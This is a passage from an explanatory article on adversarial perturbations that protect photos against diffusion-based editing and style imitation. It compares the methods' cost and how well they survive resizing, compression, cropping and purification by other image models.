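The angle brackets stand for the inner product. Making r as similar as possible to rₜ might seem equivalent, but the squared distance between them contains the term ‖r‖². Reducing it also rewards smaller errors, which is what the forger's training aims for. Park and colleagues compared several losses:

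| Loss | Size of the residual | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Enlarge the residual in any direction | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Match the target's residual | 33.2 | 0.360 |
| Push along a direction based on the target's code | 51.4 | 0.247 |
| Push along the target's residual | 52.1 | 0.069 |

Large errors without a common direction protect poorly, as the theory predicts. But the loss based on the target's code also uses one direction for all photos, and it protects much less well than the loss based on the target's residual. So a common direction is not enough, and the theory doesn't explain why one direction works so much better than another.

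The theory offers a reason why a shared pattern is less effective against personalization. The denoiser's error depends on both the photo and the pattern, so the same pixel changes can cause different errors on different photos. Causing the same error on every photo requires a different pattern for each.

### What it costs to protect 1,000 photos

These are the published times on a graphics processor (GPU), multiplied by 1,000.

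| Method | Per photo | 1,000 photos | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pattern | almost 0 | almost nothing | none |
| FastProtect | 0.04 s | 40 s | 0.8 GB |
| DiffVax | 0.08 s | 80 s | 5.5 GB |
| RID | 0.12 s | 2 min | 2.1 GB |
| PDM | 1.04 s | 17 min | 2.8 GB |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 8.0 s | 2.2 hours | 6.5 GB |
| Semantic attack | 55.7 s | 15.5 hours | 9.1 GB |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 212 s | 59 hours | 30.8 GB |

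The times come from different laboratories, so they allow only rough comparisons. Anti-DreamBooth, for instance, took 92 seconds per photo in one paper, 225 in another and over 500 in a third. The claim that RID is 4,400 times faster than leading methods relies on the slowest of these figures.

The differences matter more in practice without a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, RID would take about 18 minutes to protect 1,000 photos and FastProtect about 48 minutes. PhotoGuard's encoder attack would take more than three and a half days, and its diffusion attack would take a month.

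Per-image methods take longer on large photos, while FastProtect takes almost the same time at 2048×2048 pixels as at 512×512 because it enlarges a stored pattern. Enlarging the pattern does not seem to weaken the protection seriously. On objects photographed at various sizes, FastProtect reached an FID of 219.1 and PhotoGuard 193.5, where a higher score means stronger protection.

The table leaves out training, which matters to anyone who cannot download a finished pattern or model. FastProtect took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so it saves time over PhotoGuard's encoder attack only after some 6,000 photos. PDM took about 34 hours in total and saves time over its own per-image search after about 13,000. Training a shared pattern also takes computation. The one by Singhal and colleagues used as many gradients as 3,200 photos would need at 40 steps each.

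### Which choice suits which owner

For someone who posts many photos from a phone and mainly worries about other people editing them, a ready-made shared pattern is the practical choice. The pattern by Lee and colleagues has the best evidence, though it is visible up close. Pictures that resemble its target need a different pattern.

A publisher or platform can process images as they arrive. FastProtect suits a service with little computing power and many kinds of image, particularly cartoons, on which its patterns are fainter than PhotoGuard's. If personalization is the main danger and a second per photo is acceptable, PDM protects much better in the published tests. RID is faster on an ordinary processor, but it is made for faces and protects them less well.

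Per-image optimization still makes sense for a photographer or artist with a few valuable pictures and a good graphics card. They can choose a loss suited to the misuse they expect, and save time by starting the search from a ready-made pattern. Against personalization, Park and colleagues' loss is better than the older ones, even when used without their model.

These recommendations could change, because no published study compares a shared pattern, FastProtect, PDM and a long per-image search using the same loss and equally visible perturbations. Each of the four tests also favours its own authors' method. Nearly all the patterns were made using Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the ranking can change with a newer generator. When Park and colleagues personalized SDXL on faces protected using version 1.5, PDM lowered the face score from 0.662 to 0.461, while none of the five per-image methods lowered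 it.

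## Testing whether the protection holds

In most of the tests described so far, the protected image went straight from the protection software to the editor. In practice, websites and editors often resize, crop or compress a published photo first, and a forger may deliberately try to remove the pattern. The tester first has to decide what counts as a failed edit. A good test sequence then starts with ordinary handling and moves on to deliberate removal.

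### What counts as a failed edit

Most papers edit the protected photo and the original with the same instruction and starting noise, then compare the results. They treat a large difference as a sign of protection, but two edits can look quite different and still both give the forger what they wanted.

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six per-image protections on 2,100 inpainting tasks. As a control, they also applied pattern-removal methods to some unprotected photos. One of these methods, GridPure, regenerates a photo piece by piece with a diffusion model. Edits of the unprotected photos made after GridPure differed from the normal edits by an LPIPS of 0.416. JPEG compression alone caused a difference of 0.176. An LPIPS of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of protection if the photo has been through other processing.

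Zhao and colleagues also used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences to score how well a picture fits its prompt and how good it looks. Edits of unprotected photos scored 0.107. AdvPaint changed the edits most, with an LPIPS of 0.581 and an ImageReward score of −0.213. DiffusionGuard, another defence against inpainting, changed them slightly less, with an LPIPS of 0.557, but lowered the score much more, to −0.455. With AdvDM, the edits had an LPIPS of 0.488 and scored 0.031, so they were clearly different from edits of unprotected photos but not much worse.

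ImageReward doesn't check whether the edited picture still shows the same person, so an editing model that draws an attractive stranger can score well even though the forgery has failed. A better test would check whether the edit followed the instruction and whether it still shows the original subject, since a forger needs both. Human raters judged edits in roughly this way in the test of VETO, the method that spreads out an editing model's attention. A vision-language model can judge larger collections, but researchers should compare its judgments with those of people on a sample.

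Whether a protection holds also depends on the number of attempts. Researchers usually fix the starting noise to make a fair comparison, but a forger can run the editor repeatedly with different noise and keep the best result. If a protection stops 90% of single edits and the attempts are independent, a forger who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Resizing

Phones and cameras produce photos of 10 megapixels or more, but current editors shrink them before encoding. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that editors work at between 0.25 and 4.2 megapixels. A 12-megapixel photo would then shrink by a factor of about 1.7 to 7 along each side, and the owner doesn't know the exact factor.

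Shrinking a photo averages neighbouring pixels, so fine patterns largely cancel out. Suppose a pattern moves each pixel value by 4, up or down at random. Shrinking the photo to a quarter of its width and height averages blocks of 16 pixels, which leaves a typical change of only 1. A pattern made of larger patches survives better because neighbouring changes have the same sign.

Computing the pattern on a small copy and enlarging it helps only if the editor works at a similar size. Averaging the loss over random sizes covers the middle of the range better than the ends. SRIM, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, tries to protect the photo at its weakest size:

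1. Work out the range of possible shrink factors from the photo's size, and choose a few factors across that range, each 1.4 times the one before.
2. Pick one of these factors at random, with probability proportional to exp(−rₖ/τ). Here rₖ is a running average of how far the pattern moves the photo's code at factor k, and τ = 0.1.
3. Shrink the protected photo by that factor and use the gradient to update the full-size pattern so that the code moves further.
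4. Repeat for 200 steps.

If the code moves by 1.5 at one factor and 1.4 at another, the software picks the weaker one about 2.7 times as often.

The researchers tested 160 photos with a median size of 11.3 megapixels, using two editing instructions and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the LPIPS between edits of the protected and original photos at the factor where each protection was weakest.

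| Protection | FLUX.2-klein 4B | FLUX.2-klein 9B | FLUX.2-dev | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method, computed at one megapixel | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Best older method, averaged over sizes | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| SRIM's loss, averaged over sizes | 0.382 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.450 | 0.386 | 0.269 |

The first row covers only one older method on FLUX.2-dev. The three FLUX.2 editors share the encoder used to compute the patterns, so the results don't show that the patterns transfer to an unknown encoder.

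The older methods lose most of their effect, even though the patterns are still in the files. SRIM does much better. Covering both ends of the range of sizes seems to be enough for this, and favouring the weakest size is not the main reason. In a smaller test, picking the factors almost evenly gave a worst-case score of 0.406, compared with 0.398 for the default setting.

SRIM's patterns are also easier to see after shrinking. At one megapixel, the protected photos differed from the originals by an LPIPS of 0.207, compared with 0.153 for Mist averaged over sizes. When the researchers adjusted the budgets so that this difference was 0.10 for each method, SRIM's worst-case score was 0.341, compared with 0.159 for the best older method. SRIM therefore keeps its advantage when the visible difference is equal, but the study measured that advantage only with similarity scores and doesn't show how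 many edits failed.

SRIM computes a separate pattern for each photo. Lee and colleagues tested their shared pattern on 512×512 images, the size it was made for. Anyone who enlarges the pattern for a 12-megapixel photo should test the result at several editor sizes before relying on it.

### Compression and cropping

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and stores fine detail less precisely than broad changes in brightness and colour. Its effect on protection varies considerably. After compression, the LPIPS between edits fell from 0.606 to 0.511 for the shared pattern, while SRIM's worst-case score fell from 0.398 to 0.150 in a test on 40 photos. Protection that survives every resize may therefore not survive an ordinary upload.

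Zhao and colleagues found similar variation among older methods. Compression lowered DiffusionGuard's LPIPS from 0.557 to 0.339, but PhotoGuard's only from 0.554 to 0.462. Compressing an unprotected photo also changes how it is edited, so the scores after compression somewhat overstate the protection.

Cropping removes part of the pattern, and the editor may then enlarge what is left. The shared pattern's occasional failures in inpainting suggest that these changes matter, but Lee and colleagues list no test of ordinary cropping. Work on watermarks, which are hidden marks for tracing an image, shows the danger. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) destroyed a recent watermark with a barely noticeable crop, although its makers had designed it to survive editing. Any test of a protective pattern should include crops of several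 sizes, followed by the resizing and compression that a website would apply.

### Purification

Someone may purify a photo deliberately, or do so by accident, for example when improving its quality with an AI tool. Lee and colleagues tested their shared pattern against JPEG compression and three methods that regenerate the photo with a diffusion model. The table gives the LPIPS between edits of the protected and original photos. FastProtect is the method that picks from a few ready-made patterns, and the other three compute a pattern for each photo.

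| Processing before the edit | Shared pattern | PhotoGuard, encoder | PhotoGuard, diffusion | Semantic attack | FastProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.490 | 0.451 |
| JPEG | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.484 | 0.429 | 0.377 |
| GridPure | 0.410 | 0.407 | 0.417 | 0.377 | 0.340 |
| Conditional DiffPure | 0.568 | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.438 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 0.427 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.387 | 0.382 |

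The shared pattern holds up against these general methods about as well as the per-image patterns do, so sharing a pattern does not in itself make it easier for them to remove. But it is hard to say how much protection remains, because the table has no figures for unprotected photos processed the same way. In the control by Zhao and colleagues, GridPure changed edits by 0.416 with no pattern present, about the same as the 0.410 here. Their test used inpainting, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the 0.410 could come from GridPure itself.

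The similarity between the original photo and its edit is another measure of whether the protection holds. It was 0.744 without protection and 0.673 with the shared pattern, a drop of 0.071. GridPure raised the similarity to 0.717, leaving 38% of that drop, and Noisy Upscaling raised it to 0.723, leaving 30%.

#### When another model cleans the photo

A protection optimized for one model may have no effect on a model with a different design. For a classifier, this only means that the attack fails to transfer. Zhao and colleagues point out that the consequences are worse with image generators, because a forger can use the unaffected model to produce a clean copy of the photo and then edit that copy with the model the pattern was meant to disrupt.

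They tested this with EditorClean, a purification method based on a FLUX model, against protections computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained it on ordinary public images, without examples of the protections. These are the results for edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model:

| Protection | LPIPS before / after | ImageReward before / after |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 0.258 | 0.107 / 0.063 |
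| AdvPaint | 0.581 / 0.270 | −0.213 / 0.054 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.557 / 0.271 | −0.455 / 0.054 |
| AdvDM | 0.488 / 0.310 | 0.031 / 0.129 |
| Mist | 0.555 / 0.343 | −0.244 / 0.048 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.554 / 0.365 | −0.248 / 0.015 |

In the first row, EditorClean changes the edit of an unprotected photo by 0.258. The figures for AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard are 0.270 and 0.271, so these protections have almost no effect left. PhotoGuard and Mist, which both move the photo's code towards a target, retain slightly more of their effect. But as measured by ImageReward, edits of the cleaned photos are close to normal quality for all five protections.

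The test did not include a shared pattern. Lee and colleagues' shared pattern was also made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to survive better than the protections that were tested.

#### Tools for artists

Protection against style imitation faces the same problem. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2025) showed that simple processing was enough to weaken tools such as Glaze and Mist. Noisy Upscaling in the table above comes from this work. Hönig and colleagues relied on human judges, which matters because an imitation can differ from the artist's pictures and still copy the style convincingly.

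LightShed, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, learns to recognize the added perturbation and subtract it. It learns from pairs of clean and protected images, which anyone can make with a publicly available protection tool. This works only if the perturbations for different images have something in common, so computing a new perturbation for each image doesn't guarantee that it will be hard to predict.

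Pleimling and colleagues tested whether attackers still need such specialized methods. They used general image models, without adapting them to any protection, in eight case studies covering six protection schemes, including watermarks. In one study, they trained a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist and used a classifier to identify the style of the generated pictures. "Van Gogh" was among the classifier's top three predictions for only 1.3% of them. Cleaning the paintings with FLUX before training raised the share to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for an earlier specialized method.

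Even after cleaning with FLUX, the classifier's top prediction was "Van Gogh" for only 4.1% of the pictures. Without a figure for a generator trained on unprotected paintings, this share could reflect either remaining protection or a strict test. The case study shows that general models can do better than the specialized method, but it does not show that they restore imitation completely.

A user study with cat photos gave a clearer result. Participants compared pictures from generators trained on unprotected photos with pictures from generators trained on photos that had been protected with Mist and then cleaned. When OpenAI's GPT-4o did the cleaning, participants judged that the pictures from the generators trained on cleaned photos fitted the description better in more than 80% of pairs. They may have been responding to GPT-4o's general improvements to the photos, but this makes little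 difference to an imitator.

The same study found that LightShed did not remove Mist effectively. In over 85% of pairs, participants preferred pictures generated from clean training photos to those generated from photos purified by LightShed. The study had only 15 participants and one kind of subject, so it doesn't settle how well LightShed works in general. But it shows that one purification method can fail where another succeeds, so surviving LightShed is not enough to show that a protection holds.

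Newer models also tend to be better at cleaning. UnGANable protects faces against GAN-based editing. After SDXL cleaned the protected images, the face in the reconstructed picture matched the original person in 64% of cases. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the rate was 78%.

### Editors the owner cannot inspect

Commercial editing services keep their models secret, so Nasery and colleagues designed MIRAGE to trigger a service's moderation software instead, by making the photo resemble prohibited content.

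The moderation software is secret too, so MIRAGE uses public image encoders as surrogates. It looks for a perturbation η that brings the photo x closer to a set T of prohibited images and descriptions:

maximize Σᵢ (average over y in T of cos(Fᵢ(x + η), Fᵢ(y))), subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Fᵢ is one of the encoders, and cos is the cosine similarity between two outputs. The method also uses public moderation models. Because the encoders work on small images, the method optimizes a reduced copy of the whole photo and several full-resolution patches. With a smaller budget of 8/255, adding the patches raised the refusal rate of xAI's editor from 17% to 75%.

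In the main test, which used 148 photos, the editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI each refused more than 88% of requests. Nasery and colleagues ran the final tests on 10 June 2026. Providers can change their moderation without notice, so these results apply only to the services as they were on that date.

A refusal is easy to count, and it stops the edit whatever the prompt. For older protections, the researchers used a vision-language model to judge whether the service had edited the picture correctly. They show that its judgments agree with human ones on six example pictures, which is a small check but better than relying on a similarity score.

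The researchers then processed 48 protected photos in various ways before submitting them to the three services. For several of these tests, the table gives the lowest protection rate they report for any service.

| Processing | Lowest reported rate |
|---|---|
| Conversion to greyscale | about 79% |
| Square crop with changes to contrast and sharpness | about 72% |
| Regeneration by a local image model | 65% |
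| Reversal of the change using public encoders | 12.5% |

Compressing the photo, halving its size and simulating a screenshot did not reduce the rate. The 65% also counts edits that were too poor to be useful. OpenAI's editor refused only 56% of the regenerated photos outright. The last result is the most damaging, although the model judge found that the processed photo no longer seemed to show the same person. A rate of 12.5% is six refusals out of 48 photos.

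MIRAGE's strongest patterns use sexually explicit material as the prohibited content, so other services with similar filters might reject a harmless portrait protected with them. The owner would also have trouble editing the protected copy with these services.

### When every image carries the same pattern

All these tests assume that the forger doesn't know the pattern. Since every protected photo is x + v, with the same v each time, anyone who learns v can largely undo the protection on all of them by subtracting it, leaving only small errors from rounding or compression. Learning the perturbation for one photo doesn't directly reveal the perturbation for another when a per-image method is used.

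The pattern can leak without a break-in. If the owner distributes it in a public app, every user has it. A clean copy of one protected photo, such as an original the owner posted years earlier, could also expose it. Anyone who obtains the pattern has it for the whole collection, including photos whose originals have never been online.

Lee and colleagues reply that their method can produce many different patterns, which should make reverse engineering harder. They point to their comparison of five targets, in which all the patterns protected images about equally well. Their supplement shows visibly different patterns made from different pictures of a tiger.

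This shows that an owner could switch patterns without losing much protection, but not whether a leaked pattern would help someone remove the others. The researchers didn't test that, and they don't report a numerical measure of how similar the patterns are. Two patterns can look different and still share a large component, particularly if the same training method produced both.

A proper test would give the attacker one or more patterns, then measure the protection of photos that carry a pattern the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker should also be able to train on pairs of clean and protected images, as LightShed does. If the photos with unseen patterns stay protected, using several patterns limits the damage from a leak. With five patterns spread evenly over a collection, a leak of one would expose a fifth of the photos. But if all five are in the same downloadable app, they would probably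 leak together.

Keeping a shared pattern secret is therefore more important than its good results against general purification suggest. A museum or photo agency could store its patterns on its own server and use a different one for each batch of photos. This is less convenient than using one pattern throughout, but adding a pattern to a photo still takes almost no computation.

### Whether imperfect protection is still worthwhile

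Protection can still be useful even if it can be removed. Nasery and colleagues describe the aim as making malicious editing take more resources. EditorClean takes about a minute per image on one older graphics card, so cleaning a million images would take nearly two years on that card. This could discourage someone who collects pictures in bulk, but a minute is hardly an obstacle for someone who wants to edit a single photo of a particular person.

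The cost argument is weakest when a shared pattern has leaked, because subtracting a known pattern takes almost no time and would add little expense even for the bulk collector. The argument is stronger when the attacker has to regenerate each picture and check that the result is still good enough to use.

Another response is to design the pattern to survive the processing it will undergo. SRIM shows that this can work for resizing, and Park and colleagues trained their protective diffusion model with random compression and resizing. Designing patterns to survive a powerful image model has proved harder. Pleimling and colleagues added SDXL to the process that computes UnGANable's patterns and tested the new patterns on 17 images from which SDXL had previously removed the protection. The protection survived on about three of them (17%).

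The optimization stopped improving after four rounds, so the failure may partly reflect a poor training method and doesn't prove that such training is impossible. Pleimling and colleagues got a similar result with SIREN, which marks images so their owner can detect unauthorized training. The image model removed the mark from the tested samples even after they had prepared the mark for that model.

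Patterns made of broad changes may be more promising than fine noise. Pleimling and colleagues recommend research on such patterns, and the resizing study found that a FLUX.2 editor responded most strongly to broad changes. BlurGuard, a per-image method, controls how it divides the perturbation between coarse and fine detail so that the perturbation survives purification and transfers better. It was still ineffective on the three commercial editors in the MIRAGE tests. That result concerns transfer and doesn't show how well BlurGuard survives purification on an open model.

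Developers can also update their tools when someone finds a way around them, as they did with Glaze 2.1. An update can protect new pictures against a known removal method, and it gives artists a reason not to rely on an old version.

Sceptics answer that an update does nothing for copies other people already have. Pleimling and colleagues stress that the defender has only one chance, while Zhao and colleagues point out that the owner can't control what happens to a picture once it is published. An artist can replace the file on their own website, but an imitator who saved the earlier copy can keep it until a better way to remove the protection appears.

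This makes image protection different from most computer security, where an update can close a weakness. Testing against the newest available image models gives a better idea of the present risk, but it can't show whether the picture will withstand models that don't exist yet, as it also has to.
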